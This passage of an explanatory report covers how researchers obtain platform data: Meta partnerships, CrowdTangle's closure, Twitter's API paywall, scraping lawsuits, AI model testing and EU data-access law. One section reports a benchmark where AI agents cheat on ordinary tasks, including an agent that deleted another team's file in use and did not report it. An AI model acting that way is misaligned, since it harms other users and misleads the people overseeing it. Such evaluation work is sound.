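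Hendrix and Barrett argue that Meta's leaked internal documents are better evidence than the experiments. Some of these documents cover effects that the experiments could not detect. For example, Meta's researchers recorded complaints from European politicians that Facebook created a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics". But complaints are weaker evidence of cause than a randomised comparison, and outsiders see only the documents that someone chose to leak. It seems best to use the experiments to assess short-term effects on individual users and the documents to decide what else to study.

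The disagreement continued in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, this time over the research itself. In an essay on science communication, Krause and colleagues had written that work from the project gave industry partners control over the coding of variables. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly rejected this in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, though they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories, nobody else can replicate their findings.

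Both sides have a point. The academics chose what to measure and how to analyse it, so it is misleading to say that Meta controlled the variables. But Meta's software classified sources as like-minded, and its fact-checking partners classified them as untrustworthy. An outside team without these classifications can't repeat the measurement on new data. At best, it can use another definition, as Bagchi and colleagues did, and then argue about how much of the difference in results is due to the definition.

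### Half of the leading papers have a company tie

The election study at least disclosed its links to Meta. Many papers don't, according to a second paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, from January 2026. They collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for links between the authors and four companies: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft.

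An article counted as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with employees of one of these companies within the journal's disclosure period (three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*). 49% of the articles had a tie, but only 20% had one that a reader could identify from the published text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

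The definition of a tie is broad. A *Science* article about Twitter with five authors would count as having a tie if one of them had written a paper with a Microsoft employee four years earlier, even though Microsoft doesn't own Twitter and the other four have no ties. Such collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding and well ahead of employment.

Large teams also push up the share of articles with a tie. Half of the articles have one, though only 21% of the 1,210 authors do. If ties were spread at random, a team of three would have about an even chance of including at least one of these authors, and a team of six would have about a 76% chance.

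However, the search missed many ties. The team could compare public records with CVs for journal editors, and the records contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Consulting, shareholdings and unrestricted gifts often don't appear in public records at all. The real share of articles with a tie is therefore probably above 49%, although many of the missing ties may belong to people the search had already flagged.

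Ties were also common among the people who decide what gets published. About a third of the editors had one, as did about 30% of the 82 peer reviewers whose names the journals had printed. None of these ties appeared in the published articles. The team estimates from these figures that only about one article in five had no author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That estimate is less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

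Nobody outside the team can check how it classified individual authors, because it has not released the dataset. It says it could not hide people's identities, which is a good reason and much like the one companies give. The team does list its own ties, including one author's role on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, from which that author received no money.

### Does a tie mean bias?

Ties to a company can bias a field even if every scientist in it is honest. If a company funds researchers whose methods tend to find little harm, those researchers will publish more, get better jobs and later review other people's papers. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. The 2025 paper gives an example from heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Some of these scientists became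 leaders in their discipline, partly because of that funding.

The 2026 paper looks for signs of this in the choice of topics. The team sorted the articles into five groups by the sources they cite. Ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, meaning how content and behaviour spread through a network. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that attributes problems to users rather than to platform design.

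However, there are more innocent explanations:

- Researchers can study network dynamics with public data and mathematical models, so they may never need a company's help.
- After 2016, companies were under pressure to do something about misinformation, and may have funded research on it for that reason.
- Topics may differ in the size of their research teams, and larger teams are more likely to include someone with a tie.
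- Companies may seek out scientists who are already prominent, in which case the topic came before the tie.

The other three groups help test whether companies steer researchers away from threatening topics. If they did, ties should be rare in mental health research, which is among the most dangerous subjects for these companies because evidence of harm to teenagers could bring lawsuits and regulation. But ties were about as common there as in the field as a whole. The election study doesn't fit the theory well either, because it had closer ties to Meta than almost any other project and yet tested ranking and resharing, which are features of the platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether ties change what scientists study or whether companies choose scientists who already study those topics.

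They also did not compare the findings of independent papers and papers with company ties on the same question, which would be a more direct test of bias. The two American deactivation experiments offer one such comparison. In 2018 Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues, working without Meta, paid people to leave Facebook and found that polarisation on political issues fell by a significant 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 experiment with Meta found no significant change and ruled out effects above 0.04 standard deviations. Someone suspicious of partnerships could take this difference as evidence of bias.

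But both experiments found that leaving Facebook makes people less informed about the news, with effects of similar size. The second experiment's sample was several times larger, so its estimates are more precise. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the presidential campaign outweighed Facebook's influence in 2020, or that the two surveys asked about different issues. Any of these could explain the gap without bias, and two studies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Medical researchers established that industry funding is associated with favourable results by comparing large numbers of trials, but there are too few independent experiments on social media to do the same.

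### A pilot without the posts

Meta's partnership with the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that promotes transparent research, deals with one weakness of the election study by using registered reports. In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are, so unwelcome findings can't be withheld. The pilot partnership was still under way in October 2025, when Bak-Coleman and colleagues described its terms.

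Four labs were selected to receive data about teenagers who use Meta's platform, for research on well-being. The labs are not allowed to request the content that these teenagers saw, engaged with or shared. They can therefore study whether heavy users feel worse than light users, but not whether teenagers who feel worse saw different posts.

The harm may depend on the content. Suppose that diet posts lower the well-being of one teenager in ten by 0.3 standard deviations and don't affect the other nine. The average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations, about the same as the margin of error in the deactivation experiment, which had tens of thousands of participants. A small lab would probably find nothing, and the journal would have to publish that null result. With exposure data, the lab could compare teenagers who saw many such posts with those who saw few, and would be much more likely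 to find the effect.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also warn that a company could analyse its data privately before it agrees to a registered report. They don't claim that Meta did this, but Meta has studied the question internally. It found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. These figures don't show that the posts caused the problems, since the algorithm may give unhappy teenagers what they already look for. The four labs could work on separating these two explanations.

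Privacy is a strong reason not to hand over what individual teenagers read and share, but a weaker reason to withhold the kind of figure that Meta's own researchers used. Meta could tell the labs what percentage of each participant's feed fell into a category such as dieting or bullying without showing them any posts.

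## What did researchers lose when Meta closed CrowdTangle?

Researchers lost a free tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the ability to repeat much of the work they had done there. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more accounts and adds view counts. But Meta gives access only to academics and nonprofit researchers, and they have to do most large-scale analysis in a clean room.

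CrowdTangle was never a research partnership, so its users could investigate whatever they liked, including Facebook itself, without joining a study or waiting for Facebook to prepare a dataset. They also had no agreement to hold the company to when it lost interest in the tool.

### What the tool showed

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded CrowdTangle in 2011. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. Users could search public posts, make lists of accounts to watch, follow a post's performance over time and download the results. The tool mostly covered larger pages and groups, which Mimizuka and colleagues describe as those with over 25,000 followers. It counted reactions, comments and shares, but it didn't include the text of comments, and it showed how many people had seen a post only for videos.

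Tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, and thousands of journal articles cite its data, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Facebook encouraged its use for years by training academics and newsrooms, and in 2020 it gave election boards in every US state access so they could spot misinformation about voting.

Fabio Giglietto, who found the error in the links dataset, used CrowdTangle in a European project on disinformation. His team's system looked for accounts that shared the same links in a coordinated way and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* describes how other researchers measured the effects of Facebook's action against groups that repeatedly shared misinformation. Researchers could do this kind of study, which tests whether the company's policies work,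 without getting the company to agree to the question.

### The list that embarrassed Facebook

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, set up an automated Twitter account called @FacebooksTop10 with Giglietto's help. Each day it listed the ten link posts by American pages that got the most engagement, meaning reactions, comments and shares. Right-wing commentators and partisan outlets regularly dominated the list. In the list for 13 July 2021, which Nieman Lab reproduced, four of the ten posts were by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro.

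Facebook's executives checked the lists and found them accurate, but still called them misleading because they ranked by engagement rather than reach, the number of people who see a post. If one million people see a commentator's post and 50,000 react, while five million see a newspaper's story and 20,000 react, the commentator ranks first by engagement even though the newspaper reached more people. The objection was reasonable, and a small survey of 173 people's feeds gave it some support. Mainstream publishers ranked highest in what those people saw, although partisan outlets also appeared. Only Facebook's employees had the reach data that could have settled the argument.

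Several executives proposed adding reach to CrowdTangle. Silverman replied that his team had already tested this, and that misinformation did well by that measure too. He warned that ranking posts by reach was not "a total win from a comms point of view". Adding reach would have fixed the measurement problem but not the bad publicity. Other executives preferred that Facebook publish selected figures in its own reports, and they won. Facebook began to publish reports on its most widely viewed content in 2021, and Giglietto found the error in the links dataset through one of them.

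In April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees on a video call that Facebook was breaking up their team, according to The New York Times' *Inside Facebook's Data Wars*. A Facebook spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*, said the company wanted to "better integrate" CrowdTangle with its other transparency work. Brian Boland, a vice president who had overseen the tool and left in 2020, told the Times that colleagues had liked its transparency "until it became a problem".

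### Three years of decline

Facebook stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in January 2022, citing "staffing constraints". By that summer, users reported that the tool had gone 16 months without an update and often malfunctioned. AlgorithmWatch reported that Facebook started an internal process in February 2022 to close the tool, then held off while the EU negotiated the Digital Services Act.

On 14 March 2024 Meta announced that CrowdTangle would close on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation asked Meta to keep it running until January 2025. Dozens of other groups sent a similar letter in May, as Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*. US lawmakers from both parties asked for a delay, and the European Commission opened proceedings against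 Meta partly over the closure. Meta added election dashboards for each EU country but did not delay the closure.

Meta gave several reasons:

- A spokesperson told Nieman Lab for *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (2024) that CrowdTangle "was not designed to measure 'reach'" and may have caused confusion in misinformation research.
- Nick Clegg called it a "degrading tool" that measured only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice".
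- Meta's *CrowdTangle*, the official closure notice, says that the Content Library will help the company meet new rules on data sharing while protecting privacy.

Critics didn't believe that the tool's limits were the real reason for closing it. Clegg also said that CrowdTangle's makers had built it "for a wholly different purpose". Alice Marwick of the University of North Carolina called this a "retcon", a rewriting of the past, because Facebook staff had trained her and her colleagues to use it. If the tool was degrading, that was largely because Meta had stopped maintaining it.

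The critics are probably right that embarrassment started CrowdTangle's decline, since Facebook broke up the team after a year of argument over publicity. Embarrassment explains the final closure less well. @FacebooksTop10 had already stopped posting in June 2023, according to Social Media Today, because Twitter had changed the terms of its API. The Content Library includes the view counts that Facebook had refused to add to CrowdTangle. By 2024 Meta was willing to share more data with outsiders than before, but with far fewer of them and under much tighter control.

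### How the Content Library compares

The Content Library has a website, where users search and read posts, and an API, which they can query only from a clean room. Meta has changed both considerably since the first tests in 2023.

| | CrowdTangle | Content Library, early 2024 | Content Library, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could get access | Academics, journalists, campaign groups and others; no new users from January 2022 | Academics and nonprofit researchers | Academics and nonprofit researchers |
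| Commercial newsrooms | Yes | No | No |
| Personal Instagram accounts | Selected public accounts | Verified, or at least 50,000 followers | Verified, or at least 100 followers |
| Personal Facebook profiles | Very limited | None | Verified, or at least 100 followers |
| View counts | Videos only | Yes | Yes, for posts with more than 100 views |
| Text of comments | No | No | Yes |
| Downloads from the website | Yes | No | Larger or verified accounts only |
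| Taking posts out through the API | Yes | No | No from Meta's own clean room |

Coverage has improved the most. According to Meta's changelog, the threshold for personal Instagram accounts fell from 50,000 followers to 25,000 in April 2024, to 1,000 that November and to 100 in November 2025. Bekavac and Mayer applied the last three thresholds to the posts that Instagram had recommended to their test account. With a threshold of 25,000 followers, 51% of the posts came from accounts large enough to qualify, compared with 89% at 1,000 and 98% at 100. The early figures may overstate the loss, because Meta applied the threshold only to personal accounts and included business and creator accounts of any size.

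The rules for downloads have changed much less. Researchers can download Instagram posts only from accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. For downloads, this threshold does apply to businesses and creators. Researchers who could see the test account's feed could now find almost all of its posts in the Content Library, but could download only about half, plus any from smaller verified accounts. On Facebook, the minimum is 15,000 followers or likes for a page and 25,000 followers for an unverified profile. A European researcher told Mimizuka and colleagues that this was a "very high bar" in a small country, where a leading politician may not reach it.

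Some gaps are unrelated to size. According to Meta's documentation, the data exclude public content from China, North Korea, South Korea and Togo, and may not include age-restricted posts. View counts go back to 2017 on Facebook but only to October 2022 on Instagram.

### Who gets in

Applicants must belong to an academic institution or to a nonprofit for which research is a primary purpose or core activity. ICPSR, the data archive at the University of Michigan, used to review applications, but CASD, a French centre for secure data access, now does. Meta estimates that the review takes two to three weeks and its own processing takes another two to three. Access is free, and Meta doesn't ask to see manuscripts before publication.

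Commercial news organisations can't apply. Clegg suggested that journalists use paid services such as NewsWhip instead, according to Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024). Meta said that journalists at nonprofits would be eligible, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) shows that on the day of the closure, a well-known nonprofit newsroom still wasn't sure whether it qualified. Excluding journalists matters to academics too, because reporters can publish within days of noticing something, while a journal article may take years.

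When CrowdTangle closed, Meta had reportedly given only "several hundred" researchers access to its replacement, the Content Library. In a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research conducted in May 2024, 32 of 36 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that eleven had applied for the Content Library and four had received access. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, but Bruns and Vodden write that approved applicants received full access only in November 2024, which left many without either tool during the last months of the US election campaign.

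### Working in the clean room

Researchers who were given access found that the clean room restricted which methods they could use as well as where the data went. Anatoliy Gruzd and Philip Mai tested it for Meta in late 2023 and described the experience in Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API*. They couldn't use Gephi, a standard program for drawing networks, and had to rebuild their methods around the software Meta allowed. They also couldn't show the underlying data to a journal's peer reviewers.

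Qualitative work is even harder. A researcher who studies hate speech will often have two people label each of a few hundred posts by hand and compare their answers. Bruns and Vodden explain that clean rooms usually have no tools for this, and researchers usually can't take out even a small sample to label and bring back. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that users may upload code and models to its clean room but not datasets. That rule also prevents them from linking posts to survey answers.

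One researcher can retrieve 500,000 records in any seven days, and Meta's clean room deletes all files on the first of each month, so even someone who uses the full allowance can never hold more than about 2.5 million records at a time. That is plenty to study one country's politicians, but not to follow millions of ordinary posts over a year. The head of a large American lab told Mimizuka and colleagues that the lab's members shared a single allowance and had to take turns.

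Another researcher in that study called the tool "barely usable" and complained about the series of logins and virtual machines needed to reach it. The interviews took place between October 2024 and February 2025, and Meta has since fixed some of these problems. It replaced the VPN software that users of its own clean room had to install, and later added a way to share saved work. Lena Frischlich of the University of Southern Denmark, another early tester, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the developers had made substantial changes in response to researchers' requests. Meta still bans researchers from taking posts out of its clean room, and presumably sees that ban as the purpose of the system.

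### Twitter's data, for $42,000 a month

Twitter had opened more of its data to researchers than Facebook had. From 2021, its academic API gave approved researchers free access to the full archive of public tweets. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that the samples the API returned were almost complete. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access.

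Twitter's new prices made large studies unaffordable. Researchers protested in an open letter, published by Nieman Lab, that $100 a month now bought 10,000 tweets, 0.3% of what they could previously collect free in a day. Packages for large users cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. Before the change, academics could get a random 10% of all tweets for a few hundred dollars a month, or about $500 according to ABC 17 News' *Academic researchers blast Twitter’s data paywall as ‘outrageously expensive’*.

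In May 2023 Twitter told academics to delete the data they had already collected unless they signed up for its $42,000-a-month package, according to 9to5Mac's *Delete Twitter data, or pay $42K/month, company tells academics* (2023). This was worse than losing access to new data because, as the Swiss research magazine Horizons points out, researchers who complied could no longer show what their published results were based on.

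Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on research in *RIP Twitter API*. They found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data. The number published each year grew by about 25% annually until 2022, stopped growing in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. If the earlier growth had continued, there would have been nearly 80% more of these studies in 2024. Some of the shortfall probably has other causes, since users were leaving the platform and some researchers avoided it because they objected to Musk. According to *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), Twitter or X appeared in 45.7% of contributions to ICWSM, a leading conference on social media research, in 2012–2016. By 2026 its share had fallen to 15.6%, slightly behind Reddit's.

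### Access that rests on goodwill

Facebook turned against CrowdTangle after the tool's data led to unwelcome headlines. A company may also withdraw a tool because a new owner wants to charge for data, as happened at Twitter. Twitter had funded some of the earlier research of Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University. In The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research*, she says that the platform went from one of the most transparent in the world to "truly bottom of the barrel".

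Social Science One's funders could set Facebook a deadline and withdraw when the company missed it, whereas CrowdTangle's users could only write letters. But CrowdTangle served far more people than any partnership, and it worked well for about five years. Researchers were right to use it, but building permanent services on it was risky. Hamilton 68, which tracked Russian propaganda, and Illuminating, which analysed the posts of US presidential candidates, both depended on its data.

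The closure also made old studies difficult to check, because Meta cut off access to CrowdTangle's historical data along with the tool. The Content Library contains old posts, but not the ones that users or moderators have since removed, and some kinds of posts are removed more often than others. When Bekavac and Mayer looked again for the posts that TikTok had shown their test account in January and February 2025, 46% of the political posts were gone by early March, compared with 21% of the others. If Facebook posts disappear similarly, someone who repeats an old study of election misinformation will find less of it than the original team did, even if that team made no mistakes.

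In *From the Wild West to the Walled Garden*, Giglietto and Puschmann (2026) call for public investment in independent research infrastructure so that scholars no longer rely on platforms' "shifting generosity". Newsrooms are already trying substitutes. Arbiter, an AI tool that tracks posts across eight platforms, has registered users from more than 100 organisations, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle*. It gets posts from academic archives, web-scraping companies and the platforms' own APIs, which the platforms can still close.

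## What can researchers do without a company's permission?

Researchers can copy public pages, ask users for records of what they saw, and set up their own accounts to see what a platform shows them. They can also test any AI model that is open to the public. These methods let researchers choose their own questions but miss most of what users see and do. The company can also respond by closing accounts or suing.

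### Four ways of collecting platform data

Scraping means using a program to copy web pages. It captures whatever the public can see, such as posts, comments and like counts. A team that keeps its copies can later count how many posts have disappeared, which is hard in the Meta Content Library because removed posts vanish from it. But scraping can't show how many people saw a post without reacting to it, or who they were.

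Businesses rely on scraping too. *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can't* (Silverman, 2025), by CrowdTangle's co-founder, describes a market of more than 250 commercial tools for monitoring social media. Silverman and a colleague posed as customers of 21 of the companies and learned that many scrape posts or buy them from suppliers that do. A university could buy the same data for up to $8,000 a month. However, the companies were vague about where their data came from, so a researcher would struggle to say what was missing.

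Researchers can collect exposure data by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, that records what a site shows them. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) built one called Ad Observer to collect political ads on Facebook. More than 6,500 people had volunteered by October 2020, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020).

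Even that many volunteers will miss some narrowly targeted ads. If they were a random sample of users, an ad shown to one user in 1,000 would almost certainly have reached at least one of them, but an ad shown to one in 10,000 would have had only about an even chance. Volunteers also aren't a random sample, since they tend to be more interested in the subject and more comfortable with technology than other users. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, adds that extensions need constant repair because companies redesign their sites. Extensions also don't work in phone apps, where researchers have to use methods such as screen recording.

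A browser extension can also rearrange a volunteer's feed, so outsiders can run small ranking experiments. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign, with more than 1,200 volunteers over ten days. When they changed how many hostile partisan posts people saw, feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. They could only reorder posts that X had already selected, and they had far fewer participants than Meta's experiments did.

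In a data donation, users download their own records and pass them to researchers. European and Californian law gives people a right to a copy of their records, so a company can't easily stop providing one. The copy can cover years of activity, including on a phone. But it mostly shows what people did, not what they saw. Nicholas gives the example of Facebook, where users can download every comment they have written but not the posts they commented on.

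Test accounts, like the two that Bekavac and Mayer ran on Instagram and TikTok, show how a platform responds to behaviour that the researcher controls. A team could open two identical accounts, linger on diet videos with one, and a week later compare what the platform recommends to each. The comparison would be good evidence about the algorithm, but it would not show how many real teenagers behave like the first account or how the videos affect them. Platforms such as Facebook also forbid fake accounts and may close them partway through the study.

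### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook threatened Edelson and McCoy and later disabled their accounts, but it did not sue them. Clark (2021), one of Facebook's product directors, says in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the company warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the launch, that Ad Observer would violate its terms. On 16 October, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook sent them a formal letter giving them until 30 November to stop collecting data. In the letter, it also told them to take down the results they had already published, according to *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that represented the two researchers.

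The researchers kept collecting data, and months of negotiations followed. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its platform. They had also been using Facebook's own research tools to study misinformation, so the company could punish them for the extension by taking away data it had agreed to provide.

Clark's main justification was privacy. He wrote that the extension had collected usernames and links to profiles, including data about people who had not installed it. In NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts*, Edelson and McCoy replied that they collected identifying information only about advertisers. Both statements could be true, because advertisers are Facebook users too and most of them had not installed the extension. But people who pay to show the public a political message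 have a weaker claim to privacy than the people who see it. The extension's code was also open to inspection, and Nicholas notes that it had undergone an independent privacy and security audit.

Clark also linked the decision to Facebook's settlement with the FTC. Two days later Levine (2021), a senior FTC official, told Mark Zuckerberg in a letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". By then Facebook had conceded that the settlement had not required it to act. The letter also weakens the argument Facebook's lawyers sometimes made during Social Science One, that the same settlement barred researchers from analysing individual records.

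The timing made people suspicious because Facebook acted hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts*. Her disclosure may have prompted the decision, but the dispute was already a year old and the deadline had passed eight months earlier.

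Facebook had offered the team a dataset on the targeting of election ads, which Clark called more comprehensive than the team's own, but they declined it. The dataset could not have fully replaced the extension, because one purpose of Ad Observer was to check how Facebook classified and labelled ads, and outsiders can't do that with a set of ads that Facebook has selected.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

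In July 2023 X went further than Facebook and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped tweets for reports criticising X for leaving hateful and false posts online. The company accused CCDH of obtaining data illegally and driving away advertisers.

Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in March 2024. His *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* opens by describing the suit as "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X claimed that CCDH had broken the ban on scraping in X's terms of service, and asked for compensation for the advertising it lost after the reports came out. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Breyer wrote that X wanted "to have it both ways", according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data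 scraping suit against hate speech monitor*. He applied a California law that protects people from lawsuits meant to suppress speech.

X had also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. According to the digital rights group EFF, which supported CCDH in court, that claim failed because X had not shown the kind of loss the law covers, such as damage to computers or data. The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether the law allows scraping public posts. A company might do better if scraping had damaged its servers, or if it sued in a state with weaker protection for speech.

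X appealed, insisting that this was a "vanilla breach of contract" case about economic losses, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). At a hearing in autumn 2026, the appeal judges seemed unconvinced. One doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information, as Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December.

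CCDH has won so far, but it has been a defendant for more than three years, and few university labs could afford such a long legal defense. Nicholas warns that researchers may abandon a project for fear of having to fight even a frivolous lawsuit.

Platforms have a legitimate reason to ban scraping, since a program that researchers use could also collect personal data for spammers or for another Cambridge Analytica. Silverman proposes a safe harbor, a law that would protect responsible scraping in the public interest. The law would need to define "responsible" carefully, for example by limiting what researchers may collect about private individuals.

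### Testing a public AI model

AI evaluators can do much more without permission, because anyone with an account can query a released model. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests covering 78 model releases. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result.

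One of the 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

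A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, but smaller gaps might be due to it. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in two of them and never in the others would score 8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A different choice of scenarios could therefore easily change the order of models near the top.

The tracker compares rival companies' products on the same tests, which none of the Facebook partnerships could do. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, although this makes it harder for other researchers to check its work. This secrecy is limited, because anyone who tests a closed model through the developer's API has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the company could in principle recognise and store them.

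### What public testing can't show

Testing can show that a chatbot gives bad advice on a subject, but not how many people ask about it. A chatbot that gets voting rules wrong in 20% of tests could mislead up to 200 people if 1,000 ask about them, or up to two million if ten million ask. In 2024 researchers found that leading chatbots often gave false information about US elections, and shortly afterwards Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions. Nicholas argues that outsiders can't judge whether the restriction did more good than harm, because they don't know how many people had been relying on Gemini or what for.

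Public testing also can't begin until a model is released, and it can't establish how training produced a behaviour. After release, the developer may change the model or its safety filters without telling anyone. Suppose a team sends a chatbot 200 dangerous requests in March and the same 200 in June, and it refuses 150 the first time and 120 the second. Chance would rarely produce such a drop, so something has probably changed, but the team can't tell whether it was the model, the filter or the hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. Facebook's break-glass measures caused a similar problem in the 2020 election study, even though the researchers were working with the company.

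### Account bans and the safe harbor proposal

A researcher who checks whether a model will help build a weapon sends the same requests as someone who wants to build one. Nicholas reviewed the privacy policies of five leading chatbots in 2024 and found that all five companies monitored users for violations of their rules. A ban for such a violation can end a study early, and the fear of one may keep researchers away from the most dangerous topics.

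Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They asked AI developers to make a legal commitment not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical commitment to protect those people from losing their accounts. A developer could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for applicants, which would help it tell researchers from attackers. At a minimum, it could explain its suspensions and hear appeals.

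"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" describes developers' own access programs as a poor substitute for independent access, because they admit few people, offer too little funding and let the company choose who takes part. Facebook's critics made the same complaint about its research partnerships in 2018.

Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security flaws, but those promises don't necessarily cover research on whether a chatbot is racist or gives dangerous medical advice. Researchers should check whether a developer's policy covers the model's behaviour, whether it rules out account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and who decides what counts as good faith. If the developer decides, the researcher still depends on its goodwill. A voluntary safe harbor also doesn't give researchers access to usage logs, because it only protects them when they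 study what they can already reach.

### Conversations that users give away

Researchers have found two ways to get real chatbot conversations without going through the developer. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered people free use of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in return for permission to share their conversations. This let them measure how often people tried well-known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, and how often these worked. Ouyang and colleagues gathered nearly 100,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people post their chats, and used them to show where standard benchmarks differ from everyday use.

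Neither WildChat nor ShareGPT is a representative sample of users. WildChat's participants found it on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, and knew that others would read what they wrote, so they probably asked less about their health or marriages than people do in private. ShareGPT contains chats that someone thought worth showing to others. Such datasets are good for identifying kinds of misuse but poor for estimating how common they are.

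Nicholas's report for CDT proposed three ways to get better data in August 2024:

- Developers would let users donate their chats to researchers, ideally through an API with a clear consent form.
- They would publish statistics on how people use their products in sensitive areas such as health, finance and education, along with their methods.
- They would try out direct access for researchers, using clean rooms or differential privacy, or by running researchers' queries for them.

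At the time, ChatGPT let users download their conversations, but Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's chatbot and Grok did not, and no major developer was known to share chat logs with outside researchers. The companies had both privacy concerns and commercial reasons for not sharing them. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, had used 70,000 ShareGPT conversations to train an imitation of the leading chatbots for about $300.

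The second proposal has made visible progress. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both published analyses of large samples of their users' conversations. Thanks to these, outsiders know far more than they did in 2024, but only the companies hold the underlying chats, just as only Facebook held the viewing data behind its reports on widely viewed posts. Even full access to the chats would leave some questions open. Nicholas points out that someone who asks for an email demanding payment of a bill may be a fraudster or may just dread an awkward conversation.

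Donated data could let outsiders check the companies' figures. If a developer offers no suitable tool, researchers can ask volunteers to install an extension that records their chats, as Ad Observer recorded ads. Nicholas therefore wanted lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data this way with users' consent. Members of the US Congress had proposed several such protections for social media research after Facebook shut out the NYU team, but in November 2025 Silverman was still asking for one.

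## Does a legal right to data remove the dependence?

A legal right removes part of the dependence, because a regulator can order a company to share data it would rather keep. Researchers in the EU have been able to request non-public data under such a right since October 2025, but regulators had not approved any requests by mid-September 2026. The right covers only data that very large services already hold, so researchers still need a company's consent to run an experiment on its platform or to test an unreleased AI model.

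The right comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning that they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. By the end of August 2026 the Commission had designated 28 services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and Google Search.

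### Public and non-public data

Researchers can use Article 40 only to study systemic risks in the EU or what companies do to reduce them. The Act defines these risks broadly, including illegal content, damage to elections or fundamental rights, and serious harm to people's physical or mental health. The procedure depends on whether the data are public.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
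|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and like counts that anyone can see | Exposure data, records of content moderation |
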